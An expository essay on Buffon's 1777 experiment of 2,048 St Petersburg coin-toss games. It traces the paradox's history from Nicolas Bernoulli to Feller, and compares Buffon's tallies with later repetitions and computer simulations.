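# Buffon's 2,048 St Petersburg games: estimating the worth of a gamble by playing it

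## The game and the question Buffon wanted to answer

The St Petersburg game is a coin-tossing game whose expected value is infinite, although hardly anyone would pay much to play it. Georges-Louis Leclerc, comte de Buffon (1707–1788), the French naturalist who wrote the *Histoire naturelle*, tried to find out what the game is worth by playing it. He had a child toss the coin for 2,048 games. The average payout was just under five écus (French silver coins), and Buffon took five écus as the true price. He published the result in his *Essai d'arithmétique morale* in 1777.

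The *Essai* consists of 35 articles, most of them on what Buffon calls the measurement of uncertain things. Their subjects range from the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow to the harm that gambling does, and include the problem of a needle falling on a boarded floor, for which mathematicians still remember him. Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010), in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, translated the first 25 articles into English. They think it likely that Buffon began editing the work in the 1760s, using ideas that went back to the early 1730s. Ducel, in *Introduction à la pensée mathématique de Buffon*, reaches a similar view by tracing several articles to older papers. Buffon may have gathered the pieces around 1762, when he discussed one of the ideas with the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. He probably reworked the St Petersburg articles about 1764,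 since they cite a book of that year. The royal press in Paris printed the *Essai* in the fourth supplementary volume of the *Histoire naturelle*. The main articles on the game fill 18 of the *Essai*'s 78 pages, according to the page numbers in Métin's *Buffon et les statistiques*.

### The rules and the infinite sum

Buffon imagines two players, Peter and Paul. Peter tosses a coin until tails appears. Paul pays him one écu if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on, doubling with each further toss. One game is the whole sequence of tosses, which may be a single toss or a great many. Since Peter can only win, he should pay Paul something beforehand, and Buffon wanted to know what amount would make the bargain fair.

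The ordinary method was to work out the expected value: multiply every possible payout by its probability, then add up the products. With a fair coin, the first tails falls on toss *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the payout is then 2ⁿ⁻¹ écus. The product is half an écu whatever *n* may be:

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 4 + 1/16 × 8 + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …

Each further toss halves the probability and doubles the payout, so the terms all stay the same size. There are infinitely many of them, so their sum grows without limit.

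| First tails on toss | Probability | Payout in écus | Sum of the terms so far, in écus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 512 | 5 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 524,288 | 10 |
| 30 | 1/1,073,741,824 | 536,870,912 | 15 |
| 40 | 1/1,099,511,627,776 | 549,755,813,888 | 20 |

The game's expected value is infinite because the payout doubles with each toss. Neugebauer's *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* compares it with a game that has the same probabilities but a payout that rises by only one coin per toss. That game also has no upper limit on winnings, yet its expected value is two coins.

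Buffon accepted the calculation as mathematically true. But anyone who went by expected value alone would have to agree to any price Paul asked, and Buffon thought that "no man of common sense" would give twenty écus, or even ten. A player who pays twenty écus makes a profit only if none of the first five tosses shows tails, which happens once in 32 games. At ten écus, he makes a profit once in 16. Buffon offered no evidence about what people would pay, and seems to have thought he didn't need any.

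### How the problem reached Buffon

By 1777 the problem was more than sixty years old. It began in a letter of 9 September 1713, in which Nicolas Bernoulli, a mathematician in Basel and a cousin of Daniel Bernoulli, put five problems to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, a French authority on games of chance. Richard Pulskamp has translated the letters as *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). In the fifth problem, A throws a die until a six appears and pays B an amount that grows with the number of throws, for instance 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 coins. Bernoulli promised that Montmort would find something "most curious" in it. Montmort replied that the last two problems were not difficult, since one only had to sum the series.

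In February 1714 Bernoulli explained what Montmort had missed. Let *x* be B's expectation. If the first throw is not a six, B faces the same game again with every payment doubled, so his expectation is now 2*x*. This gives *x* = (1 + 5 × 2*x*)/6, so *x* = −1/4, which is absurd because B can only receive money. Summing the series gives infinity instead. Bernoulli did not believe that either figure was a just price, and concluded that one should ignore cases of very small probability, however large the payment.

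Buffon's history of the problem is a little unfair to Montmort. Buffon credits him with the infinite answer and says that he and the other mathematicians regarded the question as solved, but they had felt the conflict with common sense from the start. The printed reply of 1713 does not give that answer, and in March 1714 Montmort wrote to Bernoulli that he could not believe the player's advantage was infinite.

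Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin in a letter to Bernoulli of 21 May 1728. In his version heads ends the game, which doesn't affect the numbers. He also remarked that no sensible person would pay twenty coins to play. His explanation was that mathematicians value money by its quantity, while sensible people value it by the use they can make of it. If any sum above 2²⁴ coins, about 16.8 million, gives a player no more pleasure than 2²⁴ coins, the first 24 terms are worth half a coin each, 12 in all, and the rest add one more, for a total of 13. If the pleasure of money grows instead as the square root of its amount, the price drops below three coins.

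This did not satisfy Bernoulli. He answered that a man refuses to pay twenty coins because he feels morally certain of losing, not because he has considered whether a hundred million would please him more than ten million. Morally certain means so nearly certain that he acts as if the matter were settled. If such a man treats a chance of 1/32 or less as no chance at all, the game is worth two coins to him. But Bernoulli admitted that he could find no exact point at which a probability becomes negligible. Cramer used this admission in his reply, writing that he could ask himself how much wealth would be enough for him but could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

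Two rival explanations already existed when Buffon took up the problem. He says that he first heard of it from Cramer, on a visit to Geneva in 1730, and that he thought about it for some time without working out where the difficulty lay. He then set out his ideas in a letter to Cramer, which he prints in a footnote to the *Essai* with the date 3 October 1730. The date is doubtful. Ducel, relying on Françoise Weil's work on the Buffon–Cramer correspondence, places the visit in August and September 1731. According to the encyclopedia entry *Georges Louis Leclerc Buffon*, Buffon left Angers, in western France, only in October 1730, after a duel.

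The year bears on who had which idea first. Daniel Bernoulli published a famous paper on the problem in 1738, in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, which gave the game its later name. Hey and colleagues treat the letter as proof that some of Buffon's ideas came before that paper, and on either dating they did. But Daniel Bernoulli had sent his cousin a draft on 4 July 1731, so if Buffon reached Geneva only that August, the draft is older than the letter. Cramer's solution of 1728 is older than both, and Buffon acknowledges that Cramer had already solved the question in a similar way.

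The letter contains the remark about price in almost the same words as the *Essai*. Buffon, in *Œuvres complètes de Buffon*, wrote "vingt écus, ni même dix"; the English translation gives pounds instead of écus. In the letter, he bases his explanation entirely on what money does for its owner and does not mention small probabilities. He writes that a man with a thousand million would hardly be happier than a man with a hundred million. He separates the income a person needs to keep living as he always has from the surplus that can buy new pleasures. No hope of gain can make up for losing the first. Within the surplus, the benefit grows more slowly than the sum, and ever more slowly as the surplus increases.

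### Two causes, and a limit on money

In the *Essai* Buffon gives two causes for the clash between calculation and common sense. The first, which is the newer one, is that a probability below 1/10,000 should count as zero. The second, from his letter, is that the benefit money brings, which he calls its moral value, grows more slowly than its amount. Hey and colleagues point out that the first idea was Nicolas Bernoulli's and that Buffon very likely knew this but does not say so. Both causes apply in Buffon's example of a man of moderate fortune who stakes 100,000 livres on a lottery with odds of 100,000 to one against him and a prize of 100,000 times his stake. By expected value the ticket is worth its price. Buffon thinks the man would be making a very great mistake, both because he will almost surely lose and because the benefits of such a large prize could not be proportional to its size.

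Before applying either cause to the game, Buffon makes the simpler objection that nobody could pay the largest sums. If tails first appears on the thirtieth toss, Paul owes 2²⁹ écus, which Buffon guesses to be as much money as exists in the kingdom of France. He prints the figure as 520,870,912, a slip for 536,870,912 that doesn't affect the argument. On the fortieth toss the debt would be 1,024 times larger, and all the money on earth would not cover it. He therefore strikes out every term after the fortieth, leaving forty terms worth half an écu each, or 20 écus in all. But at the thirty-first toss Peter would already have to receive more than a thousand million écus, far more than the richest kingdom in Europe possesses, so Buffon rejects the terms from there to the fortieth as imaginary too. The remaining thirty terms are worth 15 écus.

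This assumes that Paul would pay nothing if a game lasted more than thirty tosses, when he could at least hand over what he had. The probability of such a game is 1/2³⁰, so a payment of 2²⁹ écus in all those cases adds only half an écu, for a total of 15½.

The result depends little on the guess about France, because each doubling of the available money adds only one more term, worth half an écu. If France had been twice as rich, the answer would have been 15½ écus instead of 15, by Buffon's way of counting. But by the same arithmetic, the price also depends on how much the opponent can pay. If Paul could pay no more than 512 écus, only ten terms would remain and the game would be worth five écus.

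The idea was not new either, since Daniel Bernoulli had suggested to his cousin Nicolas that one must know how much the other player can pay. Nicolas disagreed, and in February 1730 he asked what A should give B to be released from such a game if A had already bound himself to pay out in it. This is a good question because it asks for a fair price regardless of whether anybody would offer the game. Still, A cannot lose more than he owns, so his fortune limits the price here too. The limit on money makes the price finite but does not bring it down to a level Buffon found believable, since 15 écus is still more than the ten that no sensible man would give.

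### Why he turned to experiment

The rest of the reduction had to come from the moral value of money. Peter should not count a thousand million écus as twice the benefit of five hundred million, so the thirtieth term is worth less to him than half an écu. Buffon held that the same is true of every term from the second onward, but he did not know how much to reduce each one. Each person could judge by his own circumstances and the use he would make of the money, but Buffon found this too vague and particular to serve as a principle. He wanted a rule that would hold for people in general.

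Buffon's solution was to compare the calculation with experience. In many cases, he argues, repeated trials can teach us the effects of chance as surely as if we had deduced them from their causes. He had given an example with dice earlier in the *Essai*. Three perfect dice show a total above ten exactly half the time. Real dice are never perfect, and a dishonest player might throw his own set a thousand times before a match and find that the total passed ten 600 times. He would then know that the odds were 3 to 2 in favour of passing, without knowing how the weight was distributed inside the dice.

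Buffon took the coin's probabilities as known. He hoped to find out what one game is worth by playing a long enough series of them, and then to work backwards from this price to the moral value of money.

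## The 2,048 games and their tallies

Buffon describes the trials in article XVIII of the *Essai*. He writes that he played the game 2,048 times, with a child tossing the coin, and gives no other details of the procedure. He reports that the games paid 10,057 écus in all and lists how many paid one écu, how many paid two, and so on up to 256.

Buffon gives no date for the games. He does not mention any trials in his letter to Cramer, so he probably made them later, at some point in the more than forty years before the *Essai* appeared. If he reworked the St Petersburg articles about 1764, as Ducel thinks, he may have written up the result then, though he could have played the games long before. He does not say what coin he used, whether he had tested it, who kept the record, or whether the games were played for money. He lists the games by payout and not in the order of play, so nobody can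 now work out how the average payout changed as the games went on.

The trials could have taken about eleven hours if the child tossed the coin every ten seconds, since about half the games end after a single toss. Later in the same article, Buffon allows two minutes for a game, including payment, and six hours of play a day. At that rate, 2,048 games would take more than eleven days. The Experimental Economics Center's *Experimental discussion of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2006), a page for students, jokes about how Buffon kept a child in one place for so long.

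Buffon does not explain why he played 2,048 games, but the number suits the problem. Because it is 2¹¹, the expected number of games of each length up to eleven tosses is a whole number.

### The results

With a fair coin, half the games should end on the first toss, half of the rest on the second, and so on. The table compares Buffon's tallies with these expected counts. Each entry in the two columns of totals is the number of games multiplied by the payout.

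| First tails on toss | Payout in écus | Games played | Total paid | Expected games | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,061 | 1,061 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 2 | 494 | 988 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 4 | 232 | 928 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 8 | 137 | 1,096 | 128 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 16 | 56 | 896 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 32 | 29 | 928 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 7 | 64 | 25 | 1,600 | 16 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 128 | 8 | 1,024 | 8 | 1,024 |
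| 9 | 256 | 6 | 1,536 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 512 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 11 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 12 or more | 2,048 or more | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (Buffon's figure) |
| All games | | 2,048 | 10,057 | 2,048 | 11,265 |

The average payout is 10,057/2,048, or 4.91 écus, which Buffon rounds to five.

Two things in the tallies look a little odd. There were 25 games of seven tosses, when one would expect 16, and no game lasted longer than nine tosses. In 2,048 games, a fair coin produces an average of four games of ten or more tosses, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 55. But anyone who looks through ten rows of figures is likely to find something unusual in one of them. A chi-squared test, which combines all the gaps between observed and expected counts into one number, gives 16.2 if games of ten or more tosses are grouped together. A fair coin would produce a number at least that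 large about 6 per cent of the time, so the tallies are somewhat uneven but give little reason to doubt the record.

### A missing game and a doubled average

Hey and colleagues give 1,060 one-écu games instead of 1,061, both in their English translation of Buffon's article and in their own table of results. With that figure, the tallies add up to 2,047 games and 10,056 écus. Buffon states totals of 2,048 games and 10,057 écus in the same article, so the missing game must be one that paid a single écu.

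The French text confirms this. A 1786 edition of the *Essai d'Arithmétique morale*, printed while Buffon was still alive, has "mille soixante-une parties", or 1,061 games, and so does a nineteenth-century edition of his complete works. The translators therefore probably introduced the error, which makes practically no difference to the average.

The mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson also gives 1,061 in *Buffon's Experiment*, an extract from his 1837 book on the probability of court judgments. He writes that one can "conclude" the counts from Buffon's report, probably meaning only that Buffon gives payouts, which the reader must convert into numbers of tosses. It is less likely that he was correcting a misprint.

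A much larger discrepancy comes from changing the rules. Many modern versions of the game pay two coins if tails comes up on the first toss, four if it first comes up on the second, and so on, which doubles every payout. The page by the Experimental Economics Center uses these rules but gives Buffon's average as 4.91, when the same tallies would average 9.82. Before comparing Buffon's five écus with a price from another source, one has to check whether that source's payouts start at one coin or two.

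### Buffon's calculation of five and a half écus

Buffon says he trusts his result because it rests on a large number of trials and agrees with mathematical reasoning that he considers indisputable. That reasoning consists of the expected counts in the table. Of 2,048 games, 1,024 should pay one écu, 512 should pay two, and so on down to a single game that pays 1,024. Each of these eleven groups brings in 1,024 écus, for a total of 11,264.

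The eleven groups contain only 2,047 games, so one is left over. Buffon says that nobody can estimate what it would pay, and he counts it as one more one-écu game, which brings the total to 11,265 écus, or 5.5 a game. He argues that having 1,025 one-écu games instead of 1,024 hardly disturbs the equality of chances, and that the leftover game could not be worth more than 15 écus, the most a game could be worth once he had struck out the impossibly large sums. Counting it as 15 écus would have raised the average by less than a hundredth of an écu.

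This second defence is a mistake. Fifteen écus was his value for a game that has not started, but the leftover game represents games in which the first eleven tosses have all failed to show tails. Any such game pays at least 2,048 écus, and even this minimum would raise the average from 5.5 écus to 6.5. Under Buffon's own rule of counting nothing beyond the thirtieth toss, such a game pays 19,456 écus on average. Adding the 11,264 écus from the other games gives 30,720, or exactly 15 écus a game. The whole difference between his earlier figure of 15 and his new figure of 5.5 therefore comes from valuing the leftover game at one écu.

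The calculation is the infinite sum from article XV, stopped after eleven terms of half an écu each because Buffon played 2,048 games. More games would have given a higher figure, as he admits.

Buffon says that the calculation agrees with the experiment "to within 1/11". He evidently compared 5.5 with the rounded figure of five, since the difference of half an écu is one eleventh of 5.5. The unrounded average of 4.91 differs by 0.59 écus, or 10.7 per cent of the calculated figure, which is closer to a ninth.

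The experiment paid less than calculated because no game lasted ten or eleven tosses, for which Buffon had counted 2,048 écus. Games of one to nine tosses paid 841 écus more than the 9,216 they should have, mainly because so many lasted seven or nine tosses. The agreement on the total is therefore partly luck, since these extra games offset some of the shortfall.

### Was the coin fair?

Poisson wanted an example of how to estimate an unknown chance from repeated trials, and was not interested in the price of the game. He argued that the chance of a coin showing a given face depends on how the coin is made, but that nobody could work it out from mechanics, even knowing exactly how the coin was made. In his view, one has to toss the coin a great many times and take the proportion of tosses that show that face.

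Buffon's tallies allowed him to do this for one particular coin. He first had to find the number of tosses, which Buffon does not give:

1 × 1,061 + 2 × 494 + 3 × 232 + 4 × 137 + 5 × 56 + 6 × 29 + 7 × 25 + 8 × 8 + 9 × 6 = 4,040

Since every game contains exactly one tails, at the end, 2,048 of the 4,040 tosses showed tails. The estimated chance of tails is 2,048/4,040, or 0.507. (In the English version of Poisson this face is heads.)

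Poisson then checked this figure against the count for each length of game. If tails has the same chance *p* on every toss, the expected number of games of *n* tosses is 2,048 × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. For games of one to four tosses this gives 1,038, 512, 252 and 124, fairly close to the 1,061, 494, 232 and 137 that Buffon reports. The fit is worse for longer games. Poisson calculated 15 games of seven tosses, while Buffon reported 25, and Poisson pointed out that a game of this length has a probability below one in a hundred.

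Poisson also estimated the chance *p* from the first three counts alone. The proportion of games that ended on the first toss is 1,061/2,048, or 0.518. Each later count should be 1 − *p* times the one before, so 1 − 494/1,061 and 1 − 232/494 also estimate *p*, giving 0.534 and 0.530. The mean of the three is 0.528, about 0.02 higher than his earlier estimate. He regarded this as close agreement. The earlier estimate is better because it uses every toss.

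Even so, 0.507 is not far enough from one half to show that the coin was biased. With a fair coin, the number of tosses in one game has a mean of 2 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 2. Over 2,048 independent games, the total number of tosses therefore has a mean and variance of 4,096, and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 64. Buffon's total of 4,040 is 56 below the mean, which is less than one standard deviation. With a fair coin, nearly four in ten series of 2,048 games would differ from the mean by at least this much.

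This does not prove that the coin was fair, since the tallies are compatible with a chance of tails anywhere from about 0.49 to 0.52. Such a small bias would be unimportant for most purposes, but in the St Petersburg game it determines whether the expected value is infinite. When *p*, the chance of tails, is greater than one half, the payouts do not grow fast enough to make up for the falling probabilities, and the expected value is *p*/(2*p* − 1) écus. If Poisson's estimate were exactly right, this would be about 36.6 écus. If the coin was fair or favoured heads, the expected value is infinite, and which case applies cannot be determined from Buffon's trials.

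### The man who tossed a coin 4,040 times

Statistics textbooks and popular histories of coin tossing often repeat Poisson's figures, reporting that Buffon tossed a coin 4,040 times and got 2,048 heads, a proportion of 0.5069. They use this result to show that the proportion of heads approaches one half as the number of tosses grows.

Buffon played 2,048 games, which took 4,040 tosses. Each game stops at the first appearance of the face in question, so that face had to come up exactly 2,048 times, and chance determined only the number of tosses. He could have got the same count with any coin capable of showing both faces, however badly weighted. The description gives the correct numbers but wrongly suggests that he decided to make 4,040 tosses and then counted the heads.

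The error barely affects the lesson. If Buffon had planned 4,040 tosses, the expected number of heads would have been 2,020 with a standard deviation of about 32, so a result of 2,048 would again lie within one standard deviation. But the short version leaves out that he was trying to find the price of a gamble, and why he stopped at a number as unusual as 4,040.

### The claim to be the first statistical experiment

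Hey and colleagues write that Buffon's 2,048 games seem to be the first statistical experiment ever reported, and they call him the founding father of experimental statistics. They add that various researchers later repeated the trials.

The claim is plausible if a statistical experiment means running a long series of trials with a chance device, counting the results and comparing them with the calculated frequencies. Buffon did all of this, and in enough detail for Poisson to reuse his data sixty years later. But Hey and colleagues do not discuss any earlier candidates, so the "seems" in their claim should be read as a real qualification.

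Buffon is better known for his needle problem. Hey and colleagues, citing information on the internet, mention that he threw a stick over his shoulder into a tiled room. *On Two Historical Aspects of Buffon's Needle Problem* (Gorroochurn and Levin, 2013) shows that, contrary to the usual story, he did not use the needle experiment to estimate π. By contrast, he published his counts for the coin game.

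Hey and colleagues do not regard the trials as an economic experiment, even though Buffon ran them to find a price. They follow a 1967 definition by Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten, two German pioneers of experimental economics, under which an experiment counts as economic only if the researcher observes the economic behaviour of the people taking part. The child who tossed the coin made no economic decision, and a machine could have done the same job.

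To study how much people value the game, one would have to ask them what they would pay and give them a reason to answer honestly. Hey and colleagues mention a common way of doing this, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) method. The participant names the highest price he would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than his, he buys the gamble at the drawn price; otherwise he buys nothing. He cannot get a better bargain by naming less than the gamble is worth to him, because his answer affects only whether he buys, not what he pays.

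## What an average over 2,048 games can show

Buffon noticed a difficulty with his price of five écus. The calculation behind it gives a different answer for every number of games. By expected counts, 1,024 games average about 5 écus each, 512 games about 4.5, and 256 games about 4. Over 1,048,576 games, the average would be almost 10.

The rule behind these figures follows from his calculation for 2,048 games, with its eleven groups of 1,024 écus each. For 2ˣ games there are *x* groups, each of which brings in 2ˣ⁻¹ écus. Dividing the total by the number of games gives

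(*x* × 2ˣ⁻¹)/2ˣ = *x*/2 écus a game.

Since *x* is the base-2 logarithm of the number of games, doubling that number adds half an écu to the figure, which can grow without limit.

One game is always left over, as in the series of 2,048. It should pay at least as many écus as there are games in the series, so it adds at least one écu to the average however long the series is. Buffon admitted that this game makes up a considerable part of the total in a short series, but he wrongly thought it negligible in a series of 1,024 or 2,048.

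### Buffon's reply about time

Buffon answered that it was "morally impossible" to play a million games. He calculated that they would take more than 13 years at two minutes a game and six hours a day. But his own figures give 2,097,152 minutes, or 5,825 days of play, which is almost 16 years.

This limit applies to one pair of players, and a hundred pairs could finish the games in two months. Even for one pair, the reply does not give a single price, because the figure depends on how long they plan to play. In one six-hour day they can play 180 games, for which the rule gives about 3.7 écus, while thirty years of such days would give about 10.5.

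Buffon says that the different figures, from a single game up to the largest number morally possible, average out at five écus. He doesn't explain how he took this average. The rule gives zero for one game and ten for 1,048,576 games, and five is halfway between them. But this makes the upper end of his range 1,048,576 games, the number he has just ruled out. If he had stopped at the 2,048 games he played, the halfway point would have been 2.75.

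### Three more series of 2,048 games

The rule describes a series in which every count is exactly as expected. Real series differ, as three nineteenth-century repetitions show. In *A Budget of Paradoxes, Volume I* (1872), the British mathematician Augustus De Morgan printed Buffon's tallies beside those of three correspondents, each of whom had also played 2,048 games. In his version, heads ends the game. He gives only the counts, and the last two rows below are calculated from them.

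| First tails on toss | Payout in écus | Series A | Series B | Series C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,048 | 1,017 | 1,039 |
| 2 | 2 | 507 | 547 | 480 |
| 3 | 4 | 248 | 235 | 267 |
| 4 | 8 | 99 | 118 | 126 |
| 5 | 16 | 71 | 72 | 67 |
| 6 | 32 | 38 | 32 | 33 |
| 7 | 64 | 17 | 10 | 19 |
| 8 | 128 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 9 | 256 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 512 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 11 | 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 2,048 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
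| 13 | 4,096 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 8,192 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 16,384 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 32,768 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total paid | | 53,238 | 45,595 | 11,515 |
| Average payout | | 26.0 | 22.3 | 5.6 |

De Morgan wanted to show that many trials bring the counts close to what theory predicts, and the counts of common outcomes are close. In all four series, including Buffon's, the number of one-toss games is within 4 per cent of 1,024. But the average payouts range from 4.9 to 26.0 écus.

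Most of this difference comes from two games of 16 tosses, one in series A and one in series B, each worth 32,768 écus. They account for 62 per cent of the total paid in series A and 72 per cent in series B. Without them, the averages would have been 10.0 and 6.3.

A game lasts 16 tosses or more with probability 1/32,768, so the chance of at least one such game in a series of 2,048 is about 6 per cent. Two of the three correspondents had such a game, which should happen only about once in 95 sets of three series. Either they were lucky or somebody made a mistake in tossing or recording.

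This kind of accident is about as likely in a longer series. Whatever the number of games, the expected number that pay at least 16 times that many écus is about 1/16, and one such game adds at least 16 écus to the average. In a series of 1,048,576 games, it would have to pay at least about 16.8 million écus, but the chance of getting one is still about 6 per cent. Playing more games would reduce the effect of each large payout on the average if the largest payouts stayed the same size, but here they grow in proportion to the number of games.

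Buffon had the opposite luck, since only about 2 per cent of series contain no game of ten or more tosses, as his did.

### Repeating the experiment by computer

In 1981 David Tolman and James Foster used a computer to simulate 1,000 series of 2,048 games, according to Neugebauer. The mean of the 1,000 averages was 9.8 écus, and the median was 6.8.

The mean is so much higher because a few series with very long games raise it. Since all the series were equally long, the mean is also the average over all 2,048,000 games, for which the rule gives about 10.5. Tolman and Foster had played nearly twice the number of games that Buffon called morally impossible, and their result was close to the ten écus he had calculated for that smaller number. With a million series instead of a thousand, the rule gives about 15.5. The median is a much better guide to what one series will bring, because it doesn't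 keep rising as the number of series grows.

Jacques Dutka's survey *On the St. Petersburg paradox* (1988) also includes a computer simulation. According to Neugebauer, Dutka ran eleven series of 2,048 games, and these together with De Morgan's three averaged 7.3 écus a game. This is hard to believe. De Morgan's series averaged 18.0, so Dutka's eleven would have had to average about 4.4, less than Buffon's own result. The chance of an average that low over 22,528 games is below one in a billion. Perhaps 7.3 is the average of the eleven computer series alone, in which case all fourteen would average about 9.6.

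In *An Empirical Approach to the St. Petersburg Paradox* (2011), the mathematicians Dominic Klyve and Anne Lauren studied the whole distribution of averages that 2,048 games can produce. Paladini (2020) reports in *Is there a fair price in St. Petersburg repeated games?* that they had read about Buffon's experiment, repeated it by computer and got an average of just over nine écus. (Paladini's payouts start at two coins, so this report halves all figures from his paper.) The large difference from Buffon's result puzzled them, so they repeated the series a million times.

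The averages clustered most densely around 5.5 écus, with a long tail of higher values that had separate peaks and gaps. One peak was at about 21 écus, because a single game of 16 tosses adds 16 écus to the average of a series and the other 2,047 games commonly add about five more. De Morgan's series A and B fit this pattern, although their other games paid rather more than usual. The gaps occur at averages that would need an improbable combination of several long games.

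Paladini also simulated 1,500 series at each of twenty lengths, from 16 to 65,536 games. He compared the medians with a formula that Eden Foley had fitted to tens of billions of simulated games. Foley's formula gives a median of *x*/2 + 1.265 écus for a series of 2ˣ games.

| Games in the series | *x*/2 | Median by Foley's formula | Median in Paladini's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
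| 256 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| 2,048 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| 16,384 | 7.0 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 65,536 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

Because of the leftover game, a typical series of any length pays about one and a quarter écus more per game than the expected counts imply.

Buffon's average of 4.91 écus was on the low side. Working directly from the probabilities of a fair coin, we find that about 8 per cent of series would average less. In Paladini's runs, only about 9 per cent of series fell more than half an écu below *x*/2, and Buffon's average was 0.59 below. Foley's formula gives 14 per cent, which seems too high. Buffon's average was less unusual than his complete lack of games beyond nine tosses, because he had more games of seven and nine tosses than expected.

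Other researchers ran longer single series to see whether the average rises. Ludger Hinners-Tobrägel's 2003 simulation, which the Experimental Economics Center summarises, averaged 2.1 euros after 10 games, 4.5 after 250, 5.8 after 1,000 and 13.7 after 2,500. His payouts evidently started at one euro, because the first ten games totalled 21 euros, which is impossible if every payout is even. Klyve and Lauren's averages, as Paladini reports them, were 3.9 écus for 1,000 games, 7.5 for 10,000, 10.6 for 100,000, 9.7 for 500,000 and 12.8 for a million. The average tends to rise with the number of games, but a longer series can easily have a lower average.

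Neugebauer calls the evidence on this growth mixed, partly because Manuel Russon and S. J. Chang found no runs of more than twenty tosses in their 1992 computer trials. But a run that long has a probability of about one in a million, so not finding one in a moderate number of games is no evidence against the theory.

In the largest of these simulations, Robert Vivian reported 268,435,456 games with an average of 17.0 écus, where the rule gives 14. Paladini reprints the counts, which are all multiples of 32. Independent games would practically never produce this. The random number generator almost certainly repeated its sequence, so that Vivian's program played the same 8,388,608 games 32 times. For that many games the rule gives 11.5 écus. A single game of 26 tosses added four écus to the average, and repeating it did not make the result any more reliable.

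### Feller's price for a series of games

In 1945 the probability theorist William Feller proved what happens to the average as the number of games grows. For payouts that start at one écu, his theorem concerns the ratio

average payout over *N* games / (½ log₂ *N*).

As *N* increases, the probability that this ratio differs from 1 by more than any chosen margin tends to zero. Hey and colleagues credit Buffon with partly anticipating the result, since ½ log₂ *N* equals his *x*/2. He derived the formula from expected counts but had no proof that real series of games follow it.

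The proof sets aside any payout above *N* × log₂ *N* écus. The chance that any of the *N* games pays more than this is at most 1/log₂ *N*, which tends to zero as *N* grows. The remaining payouts have an expected value of about ½ log₂ *N* + ½ log₂(log₂ *N*), and the second term becomes negligible compared with the first. The standard deviation of the average, counting only these payouts, is at most √(log₂ *N*), which also becomes small compared with ½ log₂ *N*. The ratio of the average to ½ log₂ *N* therefore tends to 1 in probability.

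The convergence is extremely slow. For 2,048 games, the bound on the chance of a payout above the cap is still 1/11. If Foley's formula holds for runs of any length, the median comes within 1 per cent of ½ log₂ *N* only at about 2²⁵³ games, a number with 77 digits.

Neugebauer and Paladini both state Feller's theorem too strongly. They write that the difference between the average and Feller's figure tends to zero, but the theorem shows only that the ratio of the two tends to 1. The medians in the table stay about 1.27 écus above Feller's figure, *x*/2, however long the series is. Dutka proposed ½ log₂(*N* × log₂ *N*) as an alternative price, which the theorem allows equally well because the ratio of the two formulas tends to 1. For 2,048 games, Feller's formula gives 5.5 écus and Dutka's gives 7.2, so the theorem does not fix an exact price even for a series of known length.

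Anders Martin-Löf proved in 1985 that, for series of 2ˣ games, the distribution of the average minus *x*/2 approaches a fixed shape as *x* grows, so the spread never disappears. The upper tail is very long, and the chance of exceeding *x*/2 by a large amount only roughly halves when that amount doubles. For numbers of games between two powers of two, the shape is slightly different, and the same shape recurs each time the number of games doubles.

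Feller's result justifies an entry price that depends on how many games the players agree to play. *Limit theorems for a generalized St Petersburg game* treats this arrangement as a variant of the game, with a fee set by the number of games. Feller put "fair" in quotation marks and warned of heavy losses. At 5.5 écus a game, a seller would collect 11,264 écus for 2,048 games. He would have gained 1,207 écus on Buffon's series, but lost 251 on De Morgan's series C, 34,331 on series B and 41,974 on series A.

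The formula cannot give the value of one game. Because log₂ 1 is zero, it would give a price of zero, but every game pays at least one écu.

### A finite average and an infinite expected value

Each game ends with probability 1 and pays a finite sum, so any series of games has a finite average, even though the expected value of a game is infinite. The expected value of the average is also infinite, as the Experimental Economics Center points out. This is as true for 2,048 games as for one, so Buffon's 5.5 écus is not the expected value of his average.

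Buffon also could not have concluded from the size of his average that the expected value was small. If Paul had refused to pay more than 256 écus for any game, the first nine terms of the expected value would be worth half an écu each, and all longer games together would add another half, for a total of exactly five écus. The same tosses would have given Buffon the same record, because none of his games paid more than 256. If the limit were 2²⁹ écus, his guess at all the money in France, the expected value would be 15.5 écus, and the chance that the limit would affect any of 2,048 games is about 1 in 500,000. His experiment therefore could not distinguish between games with expected values of five écus, 15.5 écus and infinity.

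A longer experiment could reveal a limit on the payouts, because the average would eventually stop rising, but detecting a limit of 2²⁹ écus would take roughly a billion games. The computer results rise roughly as Feller's theorem predicts, but their programmers assumed a fair coin and unlimited payouts, and the infinite expected value follows from those two assumptions without any trials.

Buffon did not dispute that mathematics, but he wanted a price that a sensible person could use. For someone playing about 2,048 games, five écus is a reasonable, slightly low estimate of the average payout per game. Peter, however, was buying only one game, and at five écus he would have a seven-in-eight chance of losing money.

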